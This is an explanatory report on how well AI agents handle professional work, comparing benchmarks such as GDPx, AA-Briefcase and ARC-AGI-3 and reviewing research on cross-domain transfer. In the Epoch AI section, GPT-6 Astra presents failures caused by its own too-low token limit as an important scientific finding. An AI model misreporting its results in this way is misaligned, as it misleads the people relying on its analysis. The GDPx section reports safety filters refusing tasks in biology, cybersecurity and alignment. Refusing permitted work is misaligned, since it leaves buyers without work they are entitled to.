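GDPx shows that scores can be very low when a test combines scattered information with strict grading. SemiAnalysis, a research company that covers chips and AI, released it in early November 2026. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. Fourteen specialist suppliers provided the tasks. The agent usually has eight hours and makes three attempts, and its score is the average success rate, with every field counting equally.

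In one finance task, the agent works on a private equity deal in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The agent has to find the relevant facts in roughly 2,000 files, as a junior employee would. At launch, nearly every model scored zero in finance and in law. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall score, 12%. If it also scored zero in both fields, it averaged about 15% in the other nine fields. By the end of the month, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%.

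The models that scored zero may still have done useful work. Finance and law tasks are all or nothing by default, so an agent that values the company correctly but gets one clause of the contract wrong scores the same as one that submits nothing. SemiAnalysis also publishes a ranking with partial credit in the two fields, because a test on which every model scores zero can't be used to tell good models from bad ones.

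Refusals also lower the overall scores, because the main ranking counts them as failures. Safety filters stop some models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). Counting refusals as failures is fair to a buyer who needs the work done, but it understates what the models can do. SemiAnalysis also chose fields where it expects the strongest models to be most valuable, and left out others, such as real estate and government. A score of 19% therefore doesn't estimate how much professional work agents can do.

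Agents do better on other tests of office work. In one legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, the agent gets a detailed brief and must draw facts from several documents, and an invented citation makes the score zero. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra passed this test more than twice as often as Fable 5.2. On AA-AnalystAgent, which uses real spreadsheets and reports, Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. One question is how much California's Medicaid programme, which pays for the health care of people with low incomes, spent on medical transport. Astra probably gets some questions right every time and often fails on others, as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks. If every question were equally hard, a model would need to be right about 91% of the time to get the 62.5% result.

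Agents' Last Exam covers a broader range of multi-step assignments. GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher than Fable 5.2 on partial credit, but the comparison excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model did some of Fable's work. Anthropic passes some requests to less capable models when its safety filters flag them. If those nine tasks are harder than average, excluding them helps Fable. OpenAI puts Astra's cost per task at about 5% of Fable's, though it ran Fable at its most expensive setting. The College Fix's *'Far from human level'* describes a study at the University of California, Berkeley, that was apparently an earlier round of the same exam. Models including GPT-5.5 scored below 25% overall in that study and averaged 2.6% on the hardest tasks.

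### An employer tests agents on its own work

Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work, for which it already had standards. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over parts of his job to AI, which failed at all of them. Epoch AI then expanded the trial to 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. Each of six models received roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

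*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the October results. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its employees. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research topics but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes.

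GPT-6 Astra made the most revealing mistake when it had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on how much text each model could produce too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A model that is right 70% of the time when it can finish would appear to be right only 55% of the time if 22% of its runs stopped early. An experienced researcher would check why the answers were missing before drawing a conclusion.

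This is a failure of integration in the strict sense, because a fact about the software changes the right answer to the scientific question. Astra could surely have explained what a token limit does, as any current model easily can, but it did not apply that knowledge when it interpreted the results.

Fable 5.1 made a different kind of mistake by putting so much information on its chart that it was hard to read, even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's charts to work from. The human designer's version was clean and simple. Each item on Fable's chart may have been correct and relevant, so a checker who looked for missing information would have found few problems.

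Newer models did not pass either. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

The trial is small, and it gave agents no second attempt, whereas a new employee who handed in a cluttered chart would get comments and try again. The choice of tasks also hides some progress. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart the first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If testers drop each task once agents can do it, the share of tasks that agents pass will stay near zero however much the agents improve.

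### Good work with lapses of taste

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes about AI, tried Fable 5.2 on larger and less clearly defined jobs than most benchmarks contain. He gave the model short requests and left most of the details to it (Mollick, 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*).

One request was to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick into a game console. Mollick knew of no public instructions for this. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the colours and read the controls, and wrote six games that worked on the first try. This is good evidence of integration, because Fable had to design games that were playable within the limits of the hardware. It is also a software task whose result Mollick could test in seconds.

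Mollick then asked for a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service for people who sell equipment to local governments. Before the contracts opened to bids, the service would tell them which park and water projects officials were planning. The model read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues, set prices and wrote a marketing plan. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of business students had produced the same result after a full semester.

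He stopped the trial before the business opened, partly because he worried that it would take customers' money without giving them a good service. Some of the systems the business needed did not exist yet, and Fable's own estimate of the chance of success was 20–40%. The trial shows that the model can combine market research, data collection and writing into a convincing plan, but not whether it could run the company. Agents running real shops have often done badly.

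The weaknesses were clearest in a humanities project. In 1941 the poet W. H. Auden taught a literature course at the University of Michigan with about 6,000 pages of reading. Mollick asked Fable to recreate it in a form that people would enjoy. Fable researched the course, wrote about each of the 35 major works, collected Auden's published comments on them and built a website. It also had other agents criticise the text and check the facts. Mollick thought the work would have taken people months, and he found no major errors.

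But Fable's first version was a fifteen-week course with tests, accurate but dull, although Mollick had asked for something fun. When he asked for something beautiful, the model made a childish game about ringing bells. Later it explained the rhythm and wording of poems with great confidence but without considering what Auden had said about them. The model found none of these problems itself, even with critics going over every word, but it fixed each one within minutes once Mollick pointed it out.

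Mollick is unsure whether to blame the model's taste or his own instructions. Vague instructions could explain the bells, because people disagree about what is beautiful, but they are a poor explanation for the course with tests, because the request had ruled out that kind of thing. Mollick chose the tasks himself and had no human competitor for comparison. He also relied partly on other AI models to check the Auden site, so some errors may remain. The trials are still useful because they show a kind of failure that a list of requirements can easily miss.

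AA-Briefcase gives some numerical support for this. It reports the share of requirements each model met and an Elo rating based on comparing models' work in pairs. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 met almost the same share, 61.8% and 61.2%, but their ratings were 1611 and 1800. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the judges would prefer Opus's work about three times out of four. Something other than the listed requirements must explain most of that preference.

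### Missing what no single source contains

AA-Briefcase comes closest to measuring whether agents can combine information. Its 91 tasks imitate projects that last several weeks, and the agent has to work from emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and large data files. The Decoder reports that weaker models missed relevant files or handed in unusable work, while stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that can be found only by combining several sources.

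Suppose an agent has to plan a product launch. An email gives the launch date as 1 March, the factory needs ten weeks' notice according to a meeting transcript, and a spreadsheet shows that nobody had placed the order by 10 January. The launch will therefore be late, but this is not written in any of the documents. An agent could summarise all three correctly and still recommend advertising the March date, and checking the summary against the documents would not reveal the problem.

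The same thing happened elsewhere in milder forms. Fable had collected Auden's comments but did not use them to interpret the poems. GPT-6 Astra had set a text limit but did not connect it with the missing answers. Both models had the relevant information but did not use one piece of it to change what they wrote about another. Such mistakes are hard for an agent to correct alone because nothing in the work looks unfinished.

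The cause of most failures on these tests is less certain. An agent given 2,000 files may fail at search, because it never opens the one that matters, or at memory, because the harness has replaced that file with a summary by the time the agent needs it. Comparing GDPval with GDPx doesn't identify the cause, because they differ in tasks, grading and fields as well as in the number of files.

A tester could separate these causes by giving an agent the same task in three forms: with all 2,000 files, with only the four that matter, and with those four plus a sentence stating the conclusion to draw from them. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time with all the files, 50% with four and 90% with the added sentence, then trouble finding the files accounts for 20 percentage points of failure, trouble combining them for 40, and trouble carrying out the work for the remaining 10.

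## Whether skill in one field carries over to another

Agents' uneven results on professional work don't show where their abilities come from. A model may be good at software, law and puzzles because its developers trained it on all three, or because learning one helped it with the others, which is called transfer. The difference matters because nobody can write training problems for every job. If transfer is strong, a model trained on mathematics and code will also improve at work it wasn't trained on. Otherwise, developers will have to train models in each field separately.

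Researchers have looked for transfer in training experiments, which can show what caused an improvement, though almost all of them use small models. They have also looked at correlations between test scores. These cover the strongest models but can't show why two scores rise together.

### How a transfer experiment works

A researcher trains each of several copies of one model on a different field, with the same method, settings and number of problems, and tests every copy in all the fields. The transfer from field A to field B is:

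transfer(A → B) = score on B after training on A − score on B before training

The copy trained on B gives a baseline for how much direct training improves the score on B. If training on code adds 1 point to a logic score and training on logic adds 25, training on code gave the model very little of what the logic test requires.

A model's score can also rise because it presents its answers better. After pretraining, a model only continues text, and it often fails to put its answer where the grading program checks. Suppose it can solve half the problems in a field but presents the answer properly only 40% of the time, so it scores 20%. Training on any other field could teach it to present answers properly and raise that score to 50%, even though it learned nothing about the field being tested.

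The set text around a question can greatly affect a model's score. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters (weights) on logic puzzles, then gave it a standard mathematics test. It scored 73.2% when the set text matched the one used in training, and 1.8% when the researchers used a different standard text.

### Six fields, one at a time

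Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems whose answers software can check, provides the fullest set of comparisons. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built it for *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. The problems cover six fields: mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and "simulation", which means working out what a short program will do without running it.

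In the transfer experiment, separate copies of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, each trained with reinforcement learning on 3,000 problems from a single field. Another copy trained on all 18,000 problems. The table shows how many percentage points the 7-billion-parameter copies gained. The third column is the average gain of the five copies that each trained on a field other than the one tested.

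| Field tested | Trained on that field | Trained on another field | Trained on all six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 17.0 | 10.6 | 19.5 |
| Code | 9.3 | 4.2 | 9.7 |
| Science | 3.7 | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| Logic | 25.4 | 2.5 | 23.7 |
| Simulation | 8.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Tables | 23.2 | 4.3 | 21.7 |

Scores in mathematics, code and science rose a lot after training in other fields. Training on science problems raised the mathematics score by 16.5 points, almost as much as training on mathematics problems did. Scores in logic, simulation and tables mostly improved only when the model was trained in the same field. In the Zebra Puzzle, one of the logic tests, the model works out from a list of clues who lives in which house and owns which animal. The untrained model scored 4.1%, as did the copies trained on mathematics, code, science or tables. The copy trained on simulation scored 4.7%,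 and the copy trained on logic scored 42.2%. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 showed much the same pattern.

Cheng and colleagues think the difference comes from pretraining. The pretraining data included a lot of mathematics, code and science, so later training in any field could bring out what the model had already learned about them. The data included much less of the other three kinds of problem, so the model still had to learn how to solve them.

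If that is right, some of the gains in the third column are not transfer. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the training rewarded answers at random. A stricter experiment would include a copy of the model trained with random rewards. If that copy also gained 10 points in mathematics, the 10.6-point gain from training on other fields would not be evidence that the model had learned anything useful for mathematics from them.

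Letting a model try each problem many times helps to distinguish skills it gained in training from those it already had. A model with an independent 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it at least once in 64 attempts 73% of the time. Training that raises this chance to 40% makes the model far more reliable, but it could already solve the problem sometimes.

On a mathematics competition, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model caught up with a copy trained on the whole Guru collection once both had 64 attempts. On Zebra Puzzles, the trained copy found solutions that the untrained model did not. The training therefore seems to have taught the model something new about logic, while in mathematics it mostly made the model more reliable at what it could already do. This explanation fits the larger model less well, because its untrained version never caught up in mathematics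 either.

The copy trained on all six fields roughly matched or beat the specialist in every field. It had six times as many problems in total but no more in any one field, so the extra fields did little harm. A developer who can collect problems in every field therefore has less need for skill to carry over between fields. But choosing problems to suit one field can lower scores in another. Compared with training on the full range, training mainly on the harder mathematics problems raised the model's score on the same competition by 5.9 points but lowered its score on a test of simple coding by 9.2 points.

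### Reinforcement learning and imitation

The training method also affects what happens in other fields. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested over 20 open models that did well at mathematics. Some had learned by reinforcement learning and others by imitating worked answers, usually from a stronger model. To compare them, the researchers defined a Transferability Index. They first calculate the average relative gain, ΔR, on a group of tests:

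ΔR = average of (score after − score before) / score before

The index is the gain in another group of tests as a percentage of the gain in mathematics:

TI = 100 × ΔR(other tests) / ΔR(mathematics)

If a model's mathematics score rises from 40 to 60 (a relative gain of 50%) and its coding score from 50 to 55 (10%), the index is 20. A negative index means the model improved at mathematics and got worse at the other tests. On tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, all nine models trained by imitation in the main comparison had a negative index, while four of the five trained by reinforcement learning had a positive index.

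These models differed in other ways, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's full reasoning, taken only from solutions with the right final answer. The other generated its own solutions and was rewarded when the final answer was right.

| Tests | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
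| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tests that need little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% instead of 51.0%, but its four individual scores average 51.0%.)

Imitation carried over to other kinds of reasoning nearly as well as reinforcement learning did. The two differed mainly in the last row, where the copy trained by imitation lost more than half its score. Huan and colleagues compared each copy's word choices with those of the original model. In a reply to a request for a resignation email to a boss, reinforcement learning had changed the ranking of 14 tokens and imitation had changed 158. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which suit a long mathematics solution but not a resignation letter.

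One explanation is that a model keeps its other skills when it trains on its own outputs. Reinforcement learning selects among outputs the model already tends to produce, while imitation trains it to write like someone else. The arithmetic of training supports this. With the usual penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model already gave a token, the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. A token at 1% therefore gets about ten times the push of a token at 90% (0.99 against 0.1). A model's own writing consists mostly of tokens to which it already gives high probability, so training on it changes the network less.

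In the controlled experiment, the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was 50 times as high in the imitation run as in the reinforcement learning run, and this could have caused some of the damage. The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* adds comparisons and concludes that training on the model's own outputs is what matters, whether the signal comes from rewards or examples. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, also question the simple contrast between imitation and reinforcement learning, and examine how the result of imitation depends on the training settings, the data and the model's ability.

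The index uses relative gains, so it gives great weight to tests on which the model started badly. The reinforcement learning copy has an index of 79.6 for other reasoning, but this would be about 15 without ACPBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about planning, where its score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Guessing would beat 10.7% if the questions had nine options or fewer, so the original model was probably failing to present its answers properly. A small gain in mathematics also makes the index large. Another imitating copy, which learned from shorter solutions, raised its mathematics average by less than 5 points and received the highest index in the experiment, 741.5.

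### When training harms other fields

Reinforcement learning in some fields can weaken a model's skills in others. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 open models trained by reinforcement learning with the versions they were trained from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the fields covered by the training and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the fields they were trained in, and changes in other fields ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24.

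Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-based subjects, using 40,000 problems for each. The mathematics copy improved at code, but neither it nor the code copy improved at questions on subjects such as law, finance and medicine. Hu and colleagues conclude that skill carries over between fields with similar patterns of reasoning. This fits their results for mathematics and code, but the copy trained on knowledge-based questions got worse at those questions, so its results can't show whether improvement in those subjects would have carried over to other fields.

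The disagreement with Huan and colleagues may come from the models' starting points. Huan and colleagues started with a model fresh from pretraining, which had a lot to gain from learning how to answer questions of any kind. Hu and colleagues mostly chose models that could already follow instructions, so that gain was no longer available.

The multi-domain study by Li and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5 on mathematics, code and puzzles: a base model fresh from pretraining and a model that could already follow instructions. Training on code raised the base model's Zebra Puzzle score from 0.3% to 31.2%, but most of this gain was probably in answering as instructed. The instruction-following model scored 31.5% without any of this training, and code raised its score only to 32.1%. This would also explain why Cheng and colleagues, with a different set-up,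 found no transfer from code to the same kind of puzzle.

Combining fields in training had effects that were not predictable from the single-field results. For the model that had only been pretrained, mathematics training lowered the average coding score by 3 points and puzzle training raised it by 4, but training on both lowered it by 23. Adding code prevented this drop and gave the best overall average, 56.6%, but puzzle scores were highest when the model trained on puzzles alone.

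### Training agents in one environment

All of these tests consist of questions with graded answers, but agents also have to act, see what happens and act again. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, in one of four simulated environments at a time and tested it in the other three. The table shows the changes in success rate, in percentage points, for a model first trained on examples from every environment except Sokoban.

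| Trained in | Change in that environment | Average change in the other three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Household tasks | +60.6 | −6.7 |
| Online shopping | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| Laboratory tasks | +20.2 | −2.2 |

Success fell in all 12 combinations of training in one environment and testing in another. In the laboratory, it fell from 18% to 13% after Sokoban training and to 10% after household training, even though household tasks resemble laboratory tasks far more closely. The paper describes Sokoban training as generalising well to laboratory work only in the sense that it lowered success less than household training did.

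Liu and colleagues suggest that training in an environment does less harm to an agent's performance elsewhere when the environment contains a lot of information and requires long plans. Four environments are too few to establish this, but the researchers tested the effect of information directly by adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw, such as the colour of a wall. This usually reduced the harm. In one case, training on shopping with the added details raised success at household tasks from 21.9% to 25.8%, while the same training without them lowered it to 17.0%. An agent that has to pick out what matters in one environment may learn to do so in others.

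A larger model gave a more encouraging result on a related task. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a 35-billion-parameter model to predict how a computer terminal will respond to a command. The model's score on this task rose by 14.2 points. Its scores also rose for predicting what happens in software projects (by 11.5 points), web searches (11.8) and an agent's calls to other tools (5.0), none of which were included in this stage of training.

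The model was predicting what an environment would do, not choosing actions in it, so the result doesn't show that it would be a better agent. The gains in the other areas also appeared within the first ten training steps, which suggests that the training brought out knowledge the model already had. Cheng and colleagues suspect the same happened with mathematics.

Most models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 35 billion parameters. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their best models, which are almost certainly much larger and have trained on many more fields. The results also show no clear trend to extrapolate from. Huan and colleagues found that two 32-billion-parameter models lost less performance on other tasks than their 7-billion-parameter versions, while Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more in the fields they trained on than elsewhere.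 The experiments show that transfer can be weak or even negative, but not how strong it is in a model such as Claude Fable 5.2.

### One number for many tests

Evidence about the strongest models comes mainly from their test scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. The method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, predicts a model's score on a benchmark from this formula:

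score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.1, the formula predicts 12% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 50% for GPT-5 and 73% for a model at 160.

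No model has been run on every benchmark, so the method links benchmarks through models that have been run on several. Suppose one model scores 73% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one, and α is 0.1 for both. Its capability, C, must be 10 points above the difficulty, D, of the old benchmark and 10 points below that of the new one, so the new benchmark is 20 points harder. Epoch AI can then compare a model run only on the old benchmark with one run only on the new benchmark. It computes the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores together.

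The index assumes that each model has a single capability, so its existence doesn't show that this is true. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to test how well the assumption fits. This technique finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second weighted sum that accounts for the most of the remaining variation.

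The first component explained about half the variation. It gave positive weights to tests of science, mathematics, code and common sense, so a model that did well on one tended to do well on the others. The second component was only just distinguishable from noise. Models at one end of it were good at acting on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and models at the other end had the opposite profile. The five most extreme models at the first end were all Claude models and the five at the other were all from OpenAI, which is why Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness". The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

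"About half" is a rough figure. The analysts filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which may have made the correlations between benchmarks look stronger than they are. Random error makes them look weaker. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 open models to separate ability from measurement error, and they warn that leaderboard scores contain a lot of measurement error.

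### Why scores can rise together without a shared skill

A separate Epoch AI analysis of 17 benchmarks found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The figure was 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, not far below the 0.79 for those in the same category. A shared ability would explain this, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" explanation. Its alternative, "contingent" explanation is that developers improve many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all.

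Training larger models on more of everything would make scores in different fields highly correlated even if no skill helped with any other. Suppose developers raise two unrelated skills by 10 points a year each through separate work, and scores on each skill have a standard deviation of 5 points among models released at the same time. For models released evenly over three years, the variance due to release date is 30²/12 = 75 and the remaining variance is 5² = 25. The correlation between the two scores would be 75/(75 + 25) = 0.75, about as high as the one Epoch AI found. It would fall to 0.25 for models released evenly over one year and to zero for models released on the same day.

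Epoch AI notes that benchmarks covering long periods show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Comparing only models of the same age would remove this effect but would not settle whether skill in one field carries over to another. A company with more money can buy more computing power and training data for every field, so its models may lead in all of them without transfer.

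Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code and its models were weaker at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers this evidence weak and gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on specialised training data. Developers would have less reason to buy that data if improving one ability improved all the others, although they might still buy it to gain a little more in valuable fields.

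The truth probably lies between a single shared ability and a set of entirely separate ones. In the Guru experiment, training in one field often helped with mathematics but hardly ever with Zebra Puzzles, which fits neither explanation. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, and a model can score 160 in mathematics but only 155 overall.

### A robot that Claude was not trained to control

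Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on the simulated robot test RoboDojo, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. This may be a case of transfer in a frontier model, because Anthropic says the improvement extends to tasks it never explicitly trained the model on. The gain of 37 points is far larger than any the Guru models made in logic, simulation or tables from training in other fields. Either transfer is much stronger in frontier models, or something in Fable's training was closer to robot control than Anthropic's description suggests.

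Though "not explicitly trained", the model may have practised other robot tasks, in which case the result shows that it can handle new tasks in a familiar field. Liu and colleagues point out that much of the reported evidence that reinforcement learning generalises is of this kind, such as a model learning to shop on one website and then using another. The model may also have learned from robot-control code or from programs that simulate moving objects. The result would clearly show transfer between fields only if the skill came from training unrelated to robots.

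Anthropic could test this by training two copies of the model that differ only in whether their data include robot tasks, control code and physical simulations. If the copy without this material scored 60%, almost all of the improvement would have come from elsewhere, whereas a score of 30% would mean the material accounted for most of it. Removing the material only from the last stages of training would cost much less than retraining from scratch, but the model would still have read about robots in pretraining. To identify the source of any transfer, Anthropic would then have to remove another field, such as software, and see whether the robot score fell.

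Outsiders can run only weaker tests. They could change the length of the robot's arms or give its commands new names, as planning researchers did with Blocksworld. A model that had memorised how to control one kind of robot should then do much worse. They could also try Epoch AI's suggestion of giving many models an unusual test and checking whether the scores follow general capability. RoboDojo would be a good candidate if some of the models came from companies that don't train on robots. A strong correlation among those models would favour a shared ability, but outsiders would have to take the companies' word for what was in the training data. (ARC-AGI-3 approaches the problem differently, by putting agents in games whose rules they have to discover.)

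## Learning an unfamiliar environment without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, tests adaptation with 135 small games without instructions. The agent has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning, whereas in a planning test it starts with every rule. Every frontier model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, but in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. The same model scores only 70% when the test discards its earlier reasoning, and people disagree about which score measures the model's ability.

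### From still puzzles to games

The series began in 2019, when François Chollet proposed that tests of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, instead of how well it performs tasks it has practised. Each puzzle in his first set, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each before and after the same change. The solver has to work out the change, such as filling in every closed loop, and apply it to a new grid. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), puts the average human time at about 30 seconds per puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, combines several rules in each puzzle and takes people about 300 seconds.

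Every puzzle is different, so memorising answers doesn't help, and progress was slow for years. The best entry in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1. Scores rose quickly once developers trained models to reason at length. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

High scores on these puzzles no longer show much about adaptation, because models have probably practised the format. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers. In one solution, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This matches the colour code used in the puzzle series, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. A developer can also have a model write millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions with a program and train on the results. The foundation believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not.

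Small specialised systems can also do fairly well. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on one ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore published only 25 games as a demonstration. The other 110 are private, harder than the public games and deliberately different from them.

### A game from the agent's side

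The instructions tell the agent that it is playing a game and should try to win, and they explain how to reply. The agent then receives a grid of 64 by 64 numbers, each standing for one of 16 colours, and a list of possible actions, which can include up to five keys, an undo command and a click on any square. The game doesn't change while the agent is choosing an action. The instructions don't explain what the keys do or which squares belong to the same object.

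In the public game cd82, the screen shows a container, some paint and a pattern in the top left corner. The third key rotates the container and the fifth dips it in the paint. A good player might try each key once, see which squares change, notice that the result depends on which way the container faces, and guess that the aim is to copy the pattern. If the guess is right, copying the pattern leads to the next level. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine earlier rules with new ones.

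The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only a basic understanding of objects, shapes, simple physics and things that move with a purpose. After the easy first level, a program that presses keys at random should almost never win.

### How the scoring works

An agent's score for a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with a person:

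level score = (human actions / agent actions)²

If the human figure is 10 actions, an agent that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. In official tests the last agent would score zero, because the foundation stops each run at five times the human figure to save money. Only actions in the game count, so an agent can think for any length of time before each one.

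ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced two scoring changes in the spring. The human baseline, originally the second-best result among about ten first-time players, is now the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. The maximum score for a level rose from 100% to 115%, so an agent can make up for a small slip on another level. Together the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

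Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2 and so on, for a total of 15. An agent that matches the human figure on the first four levels and fails the fifth scores 10/15, or 67%. The overall result is the average across all games and can't exceed 100%.

The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each one. But in its data on the 25 public games, people finished the game in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, and only 2 of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on these games.

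In *momom2's shortform*, the commenter momom2 objects that the foundation chose a measure that guarantees high human scores and heavily penalises anything slower. This is partly right. The human baseline for each level leaves out people who gave up on it, so an agent that scores 100% has matched the median successful player on every level of every game, which few people could do. But momom2 goes too far in calling the measure almost pass or fail, because an agent that takes 10% more actions than the baseline still scores 83%. The measure also can't explain why agents score below 1% when the average person gets about 48%.

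### From below 1% to 100%

The foundation tests frontier models on 55 of the private games. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. GPT-5.5, released soon afterwards, scored 0.43%. The next table shows the best-known results since then, including those the foundation published on 4 December, which Faisal reports. The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every action, while the provider's settings keep it.

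| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The models rank differently with the standard harness than with the providers' settings. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness but trails it by 2 with the providers' settings. Gemini 4 Argon gains almost 48 points from its provider's settings, while Fable gains only 16 or 17.

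Smaller models are still far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 61.3% and 2.8%. Both can often find a rule from examples they are given, but in ARC-AGI-3's games they have to produce the examples themselves by deciding what to try, and they rarely manage it.

### What went wrong in the spring

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recorded games to find out why the spring models did so badly. The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but never turned this into a rule it could use. By its sixth move in the painting game, Claude Opus 4.7 had seen that one key rotated the container and another dipped it, but it never worked out how to use the two together to copy the pattern, and it scored zero.

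Models also mistook the games for ones they had read about. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to break bricks, and wasted actions testing that idea. Its knowledge of other games hurt its play, because a slight resemblance on the screen led it to assume a whole set of wrong rules.

An agent could clear a level while misunderstanding how the game worked. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions while acting on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. This approach worked on the first level, but the second required pushing objects and matching shapes. The model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

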